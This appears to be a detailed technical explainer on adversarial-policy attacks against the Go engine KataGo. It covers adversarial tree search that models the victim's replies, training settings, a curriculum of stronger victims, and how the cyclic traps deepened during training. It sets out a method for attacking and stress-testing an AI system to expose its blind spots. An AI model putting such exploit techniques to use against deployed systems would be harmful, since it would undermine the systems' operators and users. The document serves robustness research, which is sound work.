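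Wu gives a similar explanation for why this output helps in self-play. If a player loses a game by misjudging one region, the result alone doesn't identify that region. The ownership target produces large errors there and small ones elsewhere, so training mainly corrects the network's evaluation of the misjudged region.

Two other outputs work in the same way:

- One predicts the final score. Losing by 20 points and losing by 200 are the same result but different scores, so the network can learn to tell a close loss from a rout.
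- The other predicts the opponent's next move. In victim-play, it would learn to predict the victim's reply. Its weight in the loss is only 0.15.

The final score can also affect the search directly. KataGo's search maximises utility, which depends mostly on winning but partly on the score. In the runs by Tseng and colleagues, the utility was −1 for a loss with an even score and about −1.35 for a loss in which the opponent owned the whole board. The search could therefore prefer a smaller defeat to a larger one, and its visits would no longer simply follow the policy head. Wang and colleagues say that their attack does not explicitly optimise the score difference. Still, the pass-adversary's winning margin kept growing after its win rate neared 100%, as one would expect if the score affected the search.

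The best evidence that these outputs speed up learning comes from self-play. Wu repeated part of KataGo's training with one component removed at a time. Without the ownership and score outputs, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, the largest slowdown of any component he tested. Without the output for the opponent's reply, it took 1.30 times as long. Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a blog post about KataGo, also reports that making the score a secondary objective speeds up learning. But in self-play, every game has a winning side to learn from, so the result always carries some information. The outputs probably matter more to an adversary that keeps losing, but we can't tell how much more from these self-play results.

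Wang and colleagues found that their early runs were more stable without the loss for an extra output that predicts how uncertain the game's outcome is. Tseng and colleagues turned this loss off because of that finding, but did not test the effect themselves.

The extra outputs help the adversary learn the basics, but it still needs opponents it can beat, so Wang and colleagues started the curriculum with weaker KataGo checkpoints.

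### The adversary's network and training settings

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's defaults for most settings. The main ones are:

| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 6 blocks, 96 channels | Sets the size of the adversary's network |
| Search | 600 visits per move | Sets the quality of the adversary's moves and of the policy targets |
| Batch size | 256 rows | Averages the error over 256 positions for each update |
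| First training data | 250,000 rows | Delays training until there are enough different positions |
| Data reuse | At most 4 times per row | Makes the trainer wait for new games instead of repeating old ones |
| Gatekeeping | Off | Lets each new network play without first passing a test match |
| Cheap searches | Off | Gives every adversary move the full 600 visits |
| Random komi, automatic komi, handicap games | Off | Keeps the conditions of the game fixed |
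| Game forking | Off | Stops new games from branching off earlier ones |
| Board size | 7×7 to 19×19 | Mixes short games with full-size ones |

The victims' networks range from the adversary's size up to 40 blocks and 256 channels. One evaluation of the largest takes about 48 times as much computation as one of the adversary's. The difference in computation over a whole search is much smaller, because the adversary must also run the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The difference in size also makes it less plausible that the adversary wins through better general play.

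KataGo's original training run used gatekeeping, a safeguard that let a new network replace the current one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games between them. Wang and colleagues found training stable enough without gatekeeping. It would also have been a poor test for an adversary, because beating an earlier adversary doesn't show that the new one is better at beating the victim.

KataGo varies komi and handicaps so that people can use it in many settings, while the adversary needs to win under only one set of rules. The adversary's komi still depended on the board size. Wang and colleagues intended to use 8.5 on 7×7 boards, 9.5 on 8×8 and 6.5 on all others, but a typo swapped the 8×8 and 9×9 values during training. Those two sizes made up only 5% of the games.

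35% of games were played on the 19×19 board. Games on larger boards last longer, so the 19×19 share of the training rows must have been higher, nearly half if game length grows in proportion to the number of points on the board. Another 11% of games were on boards smaller than 12×12. The second adversary, the cyclic-adversary, wins by capturing a ring-shaped group, but it never did so on boards that small. Tseng and colleagues later raised the share of 19×19 games to 53.6% to match KataGo's more recent training.

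### How many rows a 300-move game yields

In a game of 300 moves, counting passes, each side moves 150 times. If self-play gives every move a full search and stores every turn, the game yields 300 rows. Victim-play yields 150 because it doesn't store the victim's turns.

In the KataGo self-play run that Wu describes, only about a quarter of turns received a full search, and only those became training rows. The other turns used a much smaller search to finish the game quickly. At that rate, a 300-move game would yield about 75 rows. The whole run produced 241 million rows from 4.2 million games, or about 57 per game.

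With reduced-visit searches turned off, victim-play gets more training rows from each game than KataGo's self-play did, even though it uses only one side's moves. However, each game takes longer to produce. All 150 rows from a game share the same result, so a longer game gives the policy head more examples but still gives the value head only one win or loss to learn from.

If the trainer uses each row four times, the 150 rows provide 600 training samples, enough for a little over two updates. Collecting the first 250,000 rows would take about 1,700 such games.

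The cyclic-adversary's training totals are consistent with this. Its strongest version trained for 545 million steps, where a step is one use of one row, and played 1.01 million games. At four uses per row, that is about 136 million rows, or 135 per game. The games must have averaged around 270 moves, even though most were on boards smaller than 19×19. One likely reason for this length is that the patched victims could not pass early.

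The trainer doesn't draw on all these rows at once. It samples from a window of the most recent data, which grows more slowly than the total. Tseng and colleagues give KataGo's formula for the window size m after N rows:

m = (0.4 × m₀<sup>0.35</sup> / 0.65) × (N<sup>0.65</sup> − m₀<sup>0.65</sup>) + m₀

With the default starting size m₀ of 250,000, the window holds about 9 million rows when N reaches 136 million. At 135 rows per game, it covers roughly the last 70,000 games. When training switches to a stronger victim, the window still contains games against the previous one, so for a while the value head learns from results against both and may overestimate the adversary's chances against the new victim.

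## Tree search that models the victim's moves

During training, the adversary chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), as KataGo does, but it can query its opponent's network. Wang and colleagues changed the search to use this access and called the result adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS).

### The ordinary selection rule

The rule that KataGo's search follows on its own turns has a mirror image for the opponent's turns. At every position x on the way down the tree, the search takes the move c with

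the highest V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)), if the searching player is to move

the lowest V(c) − α × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)), if the opponent is to move

As before, V(c) is the average value found after move c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of visits to c, and N is the number of visits to all moves at x. V(c) is always from the searching player's side, so low values favor the opponent and the second line takes the minimum. For a finished game, the search uses the actual result. The constant α, 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight given to likely but little-tried moves relative to moves that have done well so far.

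The fraction shrinks each time the search tries c and grows slowly while the search tries other moves, so a move with a poor average still gets an occasional visit. An untried move has no average, so for the searching player, KataGo starts it at V(x) − β√P<sub>tried</sub>, where P<sub>tried</sub> is the policy head's total probability for the moves already tried at x, and β is another constant. Once the search has tried the likely moves, the remaining ones therefore start lower.

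After the last visit, the engine draws its move with probabilities proportional to N(c)<sup>1/τ</sup>, where τ is the temperature. If one move has 400 visits and another has 200, a temperature of 1 makes the first twice as likely as the second, and a temperature of 0.5 makes it four times as likely.

The second line of the rule assumes that the opponent evaluates moves with the searching player's own network, which supplies P(c) and the value estimates, and that the opponent chooses its best reply. Both assumptions are reasonable in self-play, where the opponent has the same network and runs the same search. They fail against a victim that regularly picks a losing reply in some kind of position, and an adversarial policy depends on such positions.

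### Sampling the victim's replies

A-MCTS-S, where S stands for "sample", is the variant that Wang and colleagues used to train both of their adversaries. It changes the search in three places:

1. When the victim is to move, the search draws a reply at random from the victim's policy head. If the victim's network gives a reply 90%, about 90% of the visits that reach this position follow it, whatever the search finds further down.
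2. When the adversary is to move, the search uses the first line of the ordinary rule, with P(c) from the adversary's own policy head.
3. In all counts and averages, including the final choice of move, a position has weight 1 if the adversary is to move or the game is over. It has weight 0 if the game is still going and the victim is to move.

The weight is probably zero because the adversary's value head is trained only on positions where the adversary is to move, so its estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable. Roughly half the positions in the tree are the victim's turns, so these estimates would distort every average. The search doesn't need them, because it can evaluate the position after the victim's reply instead.

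Finished games keep their full weight because the rules determine the result. This matters for the pass-adversary, which wins by passing after the victim passes. The game then ends with the victim next to move, and if that position had zero weight, the search would miss these wins.

Modeling the victim's replies also accounts for most of the search's computation. One evaluation of Latest takes about 3.34 × 10<sup>10</sup> arithmetic operations, compared with 7.00 × 10<sup>8</sup> for the adversary's network. If half of the 600 new positions are the victim's turns, the whole search takes about 1.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, 98% of them in the victim's network. This is about half as many operations as a 600-visit search by Latest.

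### A trap, worked through

Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins the game if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim answers it. It can also play a safe move that wins 30% of the time. The victim's policy head assigns a 90% probability to ignoring the trap and 10% to answering it.

Ordinary search rejects the trap, even if the adversary's own network gives the same probabilities of 90% for ignoring it and 10% for answering it. At first, the search has the opponent ignore the trap, because that reply has the higher probability. After n such visits, the score for ignoring it is 1 − 0.99 × √n / (1 + n). The untried answer scores 1 − 0.11 × √n if it starts from the average so far, which is 1. The search picks the opponent's reply with the lower score, so at about the tenth visit it tries the answer, which beats the trap. Nearly all later visits follow the answer. Out of 600 visits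 to this position, only about 24 ignore the trap, so the position's value is about 0.04.

Throughout the search, A-MCTS-S samples the victim's reply from the victim's own move probabilities, which are 90% for ignoring the trap and 10% for answering it. The victim therefore ignores the trap in about 540 of the 600 visits, so the trap's estimated value is near 0.9 and the adversary plays it.

Suppose the victim now searches before it moves and therefore answers the trap correctly 80% of the time. The trap is then worth 0.2, less than the safe move, but A-MCTS-S still values it at 0.9 because the victim's policy head has not changed. To find the correct value, a search must simulate the victim's own search, as the recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, does.

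| Adversary's search | Value it gives the trap | Real chance of winning, victim without search | Real chance of winning, searching victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.04 | 0.3 (safe move) | 0.3 (safe move) |
| A-MCTS-S | 0.9 | 0.9 (trap) | 0.2 (trap) |
| A-MCTS-R | 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the victim | 0.9 (trap) | 0.3 (safe move) |

The trap is the better move whenever the victim ignores it more than 30% of the time. A model that predicts the victim will ignore it 90% of the time, when the true rate is 70%, therefore leads to the same move as a perfect model. The adversary loses games because of model errors only when those errors change which move looks best.

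The example also assumes that the values after each reply are known, while the real search estimates them with the adversary's value head. In victim-play, this head learns from the results of games against the actual victim, with whatever search the victim uses. If the decisive moment comes after the end of the tree, the estimate already reflects how often a searching victim falls for the trap. A-MCTS-S therefore models the victim incorrectly only for moves inside the tree. This helps explain how an adversary that plans against a victim without search can beat one that searches thousands of positions.

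### Closer models of the victim

Even for a victim without search, A-MCTS-S is slightly off. A square board has eight symmetries, made up of four rotations and their mirror images, and KataGo's network doesn't give exactly the same probabilities for all eight versions of a position. When KataGo plays without search, and at the starting position of each search, it therefore evaluates several versions, turns the results back to the original orientation and averages them:

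P<sub>root</sub> = (1 / |G|) Σ<sub>g</sub> g<sup>−1</sup>(P(g(x)))

Here G is a randomly chosen subset of the board's eight symmetries, g(x) is the board rotated or mirrored by a symmetry g in G, and g<sup>−1</sup> maps the probabilities back to the original orientation. A-MCTS-S uses a single evaluation. The variant A-MCTS-S++ reproduces the averaging, so simulating the victim takes up to eight times as much compute.

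A-MCTS-R runs a new tree search with the victim's network each time the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move. If this inner search uses the same number of visits and the same settings as the real victim, it models the victim perfectly except for randomness in the victim's search and choice of move, which means it can still predict the wrong move in a given game.

This accuracy multiplies the adversary's compute by the victim's search budget. Against a victim with 4096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need up to 600 × 4096, or about 2.5 million, victim visits per move. The victim with ten million visits takes over an hour per move, so simulating it fully could take 600 hours for each adversary move.

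Wang and colleagues also propose A-MCTS-VM, for "victim model", but report no experiments with it. The attacker would fine-tune a copy of the victim's network to predict the victim's moves against the adversary. The search would then run as in A-MCTS-S, drawing replies from the fine-tuned copy. If the victim searches, its moves reflect that search, so the copy could learn to answer the trap 80% of the time without searching. Each move would take the same compute as with A-MCTS-S, but the attacker would first have to train the copy once.

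Starting the predictor as a copy of the victim requires the victim's weights, which the attacker can't access under the threat model. The attacker could instead start it from random weights and would then need only a record of the victim's moves, but Wang and colleagues expect this to take a very large number of games.

### Learning the victim from its games alone

They cite *Imitating Opponent to Win* as the precedent for a predictor trained from scratch. In it, Bui, Mai and Nguyen attacked the same simulated robots as Gleave and colleagues. Their adversary has no access to the victim's internals, so they trained an imitator alongside the adversary. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the victim's recorded behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator learns to fool it. At every step, the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives this prediction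 as an extra input. The adversary does no tree search, so it uses the prediction only to choose its next action, not to look further ahead.

In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to keep the adversary's reward low, so it plays like a somewhat stronger version of the victim. This is meant to help early in training, when there are few recorded games to learn from.

Their method builds on an attack by Guo and colleagues that rewards the adversary for its own success and for the victim's failure. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the imitator adds. Each figure is a win rate over 1000 games against the original victim:

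| Game | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | With imitator | With enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Humanoid sumo | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Ant sumo | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator doubled the win rate in humanoid sumo and helped a little in Kick and Defend. In You Shall Not Pass it made the adversary worse, and the enhanced version only brought the adversary back to its original level. In ant sumo, none of the four attacks won more than 10% of games, while an ordinary trained opponent won 39%. Bui, Mai and Nguyen explain that the victim can easily reach a draw by dropping to the ground, so training pushed the adversaries towards draws instead of wins.

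Bui, Mai and Nguyen also blinded the adversary by setting its observations of the victim to zero, but still gave it the imitator's predictions. In humanoid sumo, the blinded adversary won 69% of its games, and the adversaries without an imitator won 0% and 1%, so the adversary used the predictions in that game. The results for Kick and Defend are less useful, because the blinded and sighted figures are identical for every method, including those without an imitator.

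An imitator also goes out of date. It learns from games against the current adversary, and when the adversary changes its strategy, the victim ends up in situations the imitator has not seen. The paper gives a bound on the damage. Suppose the imitator trained against adversary A and then has to work against A*. The gap between its performance and that of the best possible imitator for A* is at most

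2K × max<sub>s</sub> √KL(A(·|s) ‖ A*(·|s))

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the maximum is over all states s. The gap vanishes as the adversary settles down. But K grows with 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which each step discounts later rewards. At a typical γ of 0.99, that term alone is 10,000, so the bound gives no useful figure for a real training run. A predictor for KataGo would face the same problem each time the adversary found a new trick.

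### What a better model gains

As a victim searches more, adversaries usually win less often. This may be because the victim plays better or because A-MCTS-S predicts its moves less accurately. Researchers can use A-MCTS-R to distinguish these explanations, because its predictions don't get worse as the victim's search grows.

Wang and colleagues first tried this with the pass-adversary, which had trained only against victims without search. Using A-MCTS-S with 200 visits, it won all 160 games against Latest playing without search. When Latest had 8 visits, the win rate fell to 15.3%. Switching the same adversary network to A-MCTS-R raised it to 87.8% against the same victim, so bad predictions had caused most of the drop. At 16 victim visits, even A-MCTS-R won only 8%, and at 32 or more the adversary couldn't win, because predicting the victim's moves perfectly helps little once the victim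 stops passing too early.

The result for the cyclic-adversary was different. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version, which had trained for 498 million steps against victims with at most 256 visits. Its win rate with A-MCTS-S++ dropped as patched Latest searched more, but with A-MCTS-R it won all 90 games, enough to put the true win rate above about 96%. Over the range they tested, then, more search made the victim harder to predict but did not protect it.

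The final cyclic-adversary trained for longer, against victims with up to 131,072 visits. With A-MCTS-S, it won so many games against victims with up to 128 visits that A-MCTS-R could not improve its results. This may be because the networks had learned during training how a searching victim behaves, which left less for the search to add. Whether full simulation would help against much stronger victims is unknown, because Wang and colleagues found that testing it would take too much compute.

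#### Simulating part of the victim's search

One way to reduce compute is to run A-MCTS-R with far fewer simulated visits than the real victim uses. To test this approach, Wang and colleagues went back to 50 games against a victim with a million visits per move, nine of which the adversary had lost. In five of those losses, a Go expert on the team found that the adversary had trapped the victim's ring-shaped group and held a winning position, then made a mistake that let the group escape.

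They took the last winning position from each of these five games and let the adversary choose again, with 600 visits of its own and various numbers of simulated victim visits. The extra cost is roughly 600 times the number of simulated visits:

| Simulated victim visits | Positions in which the adversary found a winning move | Extra visits per move | Compared with the victim's million |
|---|---|---|---|
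| 1 (A-MCTS-S) | 0 of 5 | none | none |
| 10 | 2 of 5 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3 of 5 | 60,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 | 600,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 | 6 million | 6 times |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 | 60 million | 60 times |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred simulated visits, which rescue three positions and take 6% as much search as the victim does on a move. The last two positions need so much simulation that the adversary would search more than the victim, and winning that way would be weak evidence of a flaw in the victim.

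A small simulation of the victim's search can help even when the real search is much larger. The policy head alone may miss an escape that a search finds within a hundred visits, and the real victim, with a million visits, will find it too. By simulating the smaller search, the adversary can avoid relying on the victim to miss that escape, without having to reproduce the full search.

If all three low-compute rescues had become wins, the adversary's record would have gone from 41 out of 50 to 44. This estimate is rough, because the adversary would still have had to finish those games, and simulation might have changed its earlier moves for better or worse. The test is also biased because it includes only positions where A-MCTS-S had failed, so a different search could not do worse. However, every position that the adversary solved at one level of simulation stayed solved at higher levels,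 which would be unlikely if the rescues were luck.

Wang and colleagues also tested whole games, using a weaker version of the cyclic-adversary with 128 visits against a victim with 8192. The win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, but not at every step. Each setting had only 48 games, so the win rates are uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way. Wang and colleagues recommend partial simulation for future attacks on victims that search a lot, and suggest that it might also improve training. Against a victim with few visits, the same 60,000 extra visits would take far more computation than the rest of the game.

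### More search for the adversary

Using spare computing power to give the adversary more visits doesn't seem to work. When the pass-adversary used A-MCTS-S against Latest at 8 visits, giving the adversary more visits did not raise its win rate, whereas switching to A-MCTS-R had raised it more than fivefold.

Wang and colleagues held the patched Latest victim at 4096 visits and varied the cyclic-adversary's search. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. More visits didn't help and may have made it slightly worse. A-MCTS-S++ did no better than A-MCTS-S, which uses less compute, as expected if small corrections to the victim's probabilities rarely change the adversary's choice of move.

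Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary's strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. Extra visits may also stop helping because the adversary models the victim as playing without search. A larger tree reaches deeper into the game and includes more of these inaccurately modeled replies, whereas a smaller tree relies sooner on the value head, which was trained on games against the real, searching victim. If this explanation is right, extra visits should help again when the adversary simulates the victim accurately.

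The adversary does need search for most of its wins. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against a version of KataGo that they had hardened over nine rounds of adversarial training. When the victim used 512 visits, the adversary won 81% of games with its usual 600 visits of A-MCTS, but only 13% when it played straight from its policy head. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of predicting the victim's moves from the benefit of looking ahead at all.

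### When the opponent is uncertain

A-MCTS assumes that the attacker knows which engine it is playing. When Wang and colleagues' adversaries played humans, they still modeled their opponent as Latest without search. This is a poor model of an amateur and might explain some of the adversaries' losses. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much, because the adversaries also do badly against other versions of KataGo, but they did not test this with humans.

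Later work on planning handles uncertainty about the opponent by having the search consider several possible policies. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes a tree search that stores, at each position, a probability for each policy the opponent might be following. On the opponent's turn, the search samples policies according to these probabilities, averages them, and draws a move from the average. A-MCTS-S is the special case in which one policy has probability 1.

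*Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026) uses a simpler version for pursuit between spacecraft. The pursuer's search assumes that the target either coasts or flees, and picks between the two with equal probability at every step in the tree. In the Go example, an attacker might not know whether the victim searches. Giving equal weight to a victim that ignores the trap 90% of the time and one that ignores it 20% of the time makes the trap worth 0.55, so the attacker should play it. But if a plan needs the victim to go wrong twice, picking a new victim type at each step gives 0.55², or about 0.30. The correct figure is about 0.43, because the victim stays the same throughout and one that has gone wrong once is probably the weaker type.

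### Modelling a limited opponent with one's own network

The later method most similar to A-MCTS was developed for chess. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) modifies the search of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source AlphaZero-style engine, for games in which the engine starts without its queen. The engine can then expect to win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will play the best replies, and those assumed replies get better as the engine searches more.

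On the engine's own turns, Joshi's search follows the ordinary rule. On the opponent's turns, it also follows the ordinary rule until the position has had a fixed number of visits, L. It then freezes the visit counts and draws every later reply at random in proportion to them:

probability of reply a = N<sub>L</sub>(a) / L

where N<sub>L</sub>(a) is the number of the first L visits that went to a. With a very large L, this is ordinary MCTS. With a small L, the search plans against an opponent that looks only a little way ahead.

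In the trap example, the search needs about ten visits to find the correct reply. With L at 5, every frozen visit ignores the trap, so the trap is worth 1. With L at 20, about 9 of the 20 visits ignore it, so it is worth 0.45. With L at 100, it is worth only 0.09. Raising L therefore changes the modeled opponent from naive to careful, without the extra visits that A-MCTS-R uses for separate simulations. However, the opponent's replies come from the engine's own network, so the method can model a weaker player but not a different player's particular blind spots.

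Joshi compared the two searches against a fixed opponent in games without the queen:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Ordinary search won fewer games at 20,000 positions than at 800. This is the same failure as in the trap example, where a more thorough search gave the trap a lower and lower value even though the real opponent had not become more careful. When the opponent's visits were held fixed, more search kept helping. The cyclic-adversary did not gain from search beyond 600 visits, but it is a weak player with one effective plan, whereas Leela is a very strong player that can use deeper calculation anywhere on the board.

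Joshi also tried the method in ordinary chess self-play, with L at 5 and 1000 positions per move. The search favoured moves whose refutation takes an opponent more than a few visits to find. As a result, about as many games were decisive as drawn, and many more unusual positions arose. Joshi suggests that training on such games could make an engine less prone to adversarial attacks. Testing this would require training a new adversary against the resulting engine, since resisting old adversaries has proved much easier than resisting new ones.

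## The curriculum of stronger and stronger victims

An adversary that starts from random weights can learn the basics of Go from lost games, but it has to win sometimes to learn which plans beat its victim. Suppose it loses a thousand games in a row, but in one of them it was one move away from capturing a large group. All thousand games have the same result, so the value head can't learn that this one was close. The ownership target doesn't help either, because a group that barely escaped and a group that was never in danger both belong to the victim at the end.

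Self-play avoids this problem because the two players are equally strong and every game has a winner. To give the adversary opponents it could beat, Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, a series of victims ordered from weak to strong, and moved the adversary on to the next victim once it won often enough. Without a curriculum, an adversary that could beat its victim once in a million games would win about one game on average in a training run as long as the cyclic-adversary's.

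The first wins are rarer against some victims than others, and a few of KataGo's networks were surprisingly easy to beat. Wang and colleagues tried several hard-coded opponents, including one that plays random legal moves and answers a pass with a pass if that wins the game. It won every game against checkpoint 127, a fairly strong KataGo network, playing without search. Another opponent, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search. These wins disappeared once they added the patch against early passing. Patched checkpoint 127 lost only to an opponent that copied its moves in mirror image, and that opponent rarely beat patched Latest.

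The pass-adversary could start against checkpoint 127 and probably started winning quickly. The cyclic-adversary trained against patched victims, so it needed a much weaker first opponent.

### Two ways to strengthen the victim

KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so an attacker can make the victim stronger by switching to a later checkpoint or by giving the same network more visits per move. A later checkpoint has different weights and may have different weaknesses. More visits don't change the network's errors but give the search more chances to correct them, so the adversary has to create positions where the search doesn't find the danger in time.

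The pass-adversary's curriculum used only later checkpoints. The cyclic-adversary's used later checkpoints until it reached Latest, then more visits:

| Adversary | Stages | Victim's checkpoint | Blocks in its network | Victim's visits | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 1 | 127 | 20 | no search | 50% |
| Pass-adversary | 2–5 | 200, 300, 400, 469 | 40 | no search | 50% |
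| Pass-adversary | 6 | 505 (Latest) | 40 | no search | final stage |
| Cyclic-adversary | 1–3 | 39, 49, 63 | 6 | no search | 50% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 4–6 | 79, 99, 127 | 10, 15, 20 | no search | 50% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 7–10 | 200, 300, 400, 469 | 40 | no search | 50% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 11 | 505 (Latest) | 40 | no search | 50% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 12–21 | 505 (Latest) | 40 | 2 to 1024, doubling each time | 75% |
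| Cyclic-adversary | 22–24 | 505 (Latest) | 40 | 1600, 4096, 8192 | 75% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 25–27 | 505 (Latest) | 40 | 16,384 to 65,536, doubling each time | 75% |
| Cyclic-adversary | 28 | 505 (Latest) | 40 | 131,072 | final stage |

Wang and colleagues omit stages 16 to 20 and 25 to 27 from their list, but doubling the visits at each stage fills both gaps exactly.

Checkpoint 39 had trained on 6.6 million rows of data, about 0.2% of the number used to train Latest, and its network was the same size as the adversary's. Wang and colleagues started the pass-adversary's curriculum at checkpoint 127 to save computation, because it was the strongest KataGo network with 20 blocks. They describe it as about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, which fits the checkpoint numbering, but it had already trained on 42% as many rows as Latest. The 40-block checkpoints are spaced roughly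 evenly through the rest of KataGo's training, except for 469, which they included because they had used it in earlier experiments.

A separate program manages the curriculum while others play the games, shuffle the data and train the network, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Go Attack*, a copy of the instructions for the project's code. The example command includes the setting "harden-below-visits 100", which may mean that only victims with fewer than 100 visits had the patch. However, Wang and colleagues list the patch for every stage of the cyclic adversary's curriculum. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the final adversary won 95.7% of games against patched Latest at 4096 visits and 97.3% against Latest without the patch.

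### What the promotion threshold does

The threshold affects how hard the next victim is at first. For ordinary players, ratings give a rough idea of the size of the jump. A player rated D points below an opponent should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10<sup>D/400</sup>)

Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest gains 1437 rating points between 8 and 512 visits, or about 240 for each doubling. When the opponent's visits double, a player who was winning half its games should therefore win about 20%, and one who was winning 75% should win about 43%. A 75% threshold for advancing thus keeps the next stage closer to even than a 50% threshold does. These figures only illustrate the effect, because adversaries do much better against their victims than ratings would predict.

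Even games are useful because their results are the hardest to predict. With a chance p of winning, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information on average. This is 0.99 bits at a 43% win rate, 0.72 at 20% and 0.08 at 1%. By this measure, choosing 75% over 50% matters much less than avoiding victims that the adversary almost never beats. Wang and colleagues don't explain why they chose either threshold or why they raised it when the victim began to search.

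### How the attack changed during training

To follow how the cyclic-adversary developed, Wang and colleagues saved a copy of it about every 10% of its training. They sampled five games by each copy against each of four patched victims: checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127 and Latest, all without search, and Latest with 4096 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analysed the games. Whenever the adversary won, it did so by making one key capture after the victim had misjudged the position. None of the victims lost simply by playing too cautiously.

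Early in training, the adversary won often against checkpoint 39 but improved slowly against the others. Pelrine found no consistent strategy in these games. The wins suggest that KataGo's early networks, when playing without search, often misjudge how many liberties a group has.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning consistently against checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, and its strategy was now recognisable. It let the victim build a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones in atari. The victim often made the decisive mistake itself by filling one of the large group's last two liberties to keep two of its groups connected, after which the adversary captured everything. The large group was sometimes ring-shaped, but usually not. This attack almost never worked against Latest with 4096 visits, because the victim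 could usually save the group until just before the capture, and even a moderate search would find the danger.

From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used the cyclic attack. It did very well against checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, but struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. Many of its traps were still too short, often because it had learned earlier in the curriculum to create ko fights and stones in atari, which had helped the earlier attack but were less useful against later victims.

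The adversary lost to Latest with 4096 visits by gradually smaller margins before its win rate rose sharply. This suggests that it was improving against this victim while its win rate had barely changed. But the adversary gives up most of the board when an attack fails, so the smaller margins could also mean that it was playing the rest of the board better.

The adversary needed far fewer training steps for the last part of the curriculum than for the first. After 498 million steps, it had faced victims with at most 256 visits (stage 19). It went through the remaining nine stages in the last 47 million steps, less than 9% of the 545 million total. Once it could set traps that worked against a few hundred visits, it apparently needed to learn little more to beat victims that searched far more. These later steps took much more computation than earlier ones because the victim searched longer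 in every training game.

### Deeper traps for victims that search more

A victim that searches can escape a trap if its search reaches the capture. Each visit ends with an estimate from the value head, which may rate the ring-shaped group as safe right up to its capture. If the capture is only three moves away, some visits reach it, and the lost stones lower the average value of the moves that allow it. Most visits stop short of a more distant capture, so the average still reflects the value head's mistake.

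Wang and colleagues measured this depth as "moves to capture", the number of moves between the victim's last chance to win and the capture of its ring-shaped group. They assumed that the adversary captured as fast as possible, but counted any delaying moves the victim had actually played. They compared 25 random wins from each of two match-ups:

| Adversary | Victim | Mean moves to capture | Standard deviation |
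|---|---|---|---|
| 498 million steps, trained against at most 256 visits | Patched Latest, 1600 visits | 6.36 | 2.87 |
| 545 million steps, trained against up to 131,072 visits | Latest, 10 million visits | 8.36 | 2.69 |

They replaced one unusual game with a complicated triple ko. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0143), but with so few games, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves.

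Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary had probably learned to prefer deeper traps. The sample could also exaggerate the difference, because it contains only the adversary's wins, and a victim with ten million visits escapes from shallow traps. They argue that this effect can't be large, because the adversary won 76.7% of these games, and a simple calculation supports them. The successful traps averaged 8.36 moves, so if all the traps against this victim had averaged 6.36, the failed ones would have had to average less than zero. Even at the 72% win rate the paper gives elsewhere for this victim, they would have had to average about one move. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it could explain part of it.

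It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the extra training, because both the adversary and the victim changed between the two match-ups. A victim that searches more may also play more delaying moves, which count towards the total. Testing the final adversary against the 1600-visit victim too would have shown how the extra training alone changed its traps.

More direct evidence comes from giving the victim extra search in positions where it had gone wrong. In the sample against the 1600-visit victim, six traps had only three moves to capture, while every trap in the other sample had at least five. Latest avoided five of these six short traps with 500,000 visits and the sixth with 2.5 million. Wang and colleagues also chose ten other positions from the older adversary's games, and 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move in eight of them.

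The final adversary, which had trained against victims using more search, set traps that were much harder to escape with extra search. Wang and colleagues took five positions from random games in which it had beaten a victim with a million visits, and gave the victim a billion visits at its last chance to win. The victim still chose a losing move in all five, despite having 1000 times as much search as in the original games. Against the older adversary, increasing the victim's visits from 1600 to 500,000, about 312 times as many, had solved 13 of 16 positions. Both groups of positions are small, and Wang and colleagues didn't choose all of them at random, but the gap is large.

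### Whether an attack carries over to other checkpoints

The adversary's win rate against earlier victims often fell as the curriculum advanced, which would not be expected if each stage made it a better Go player. The pass-adversary trained for only 34.1 million steps, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. For much of that time it won more than 90% of games against both checkpoint 127 and Latest without search. By the end it won 1047 of 1048 games against Latest, but only about 22% against checkpoint 127, the first victim in its curriculum. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to Latest.

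The drop is even more striking because the random player had won every game against checkpoint 127. The adversary did worse because it had learned when Latest would pass too early, and its way of getting Latest to pass usually failed against checkpoint 127.

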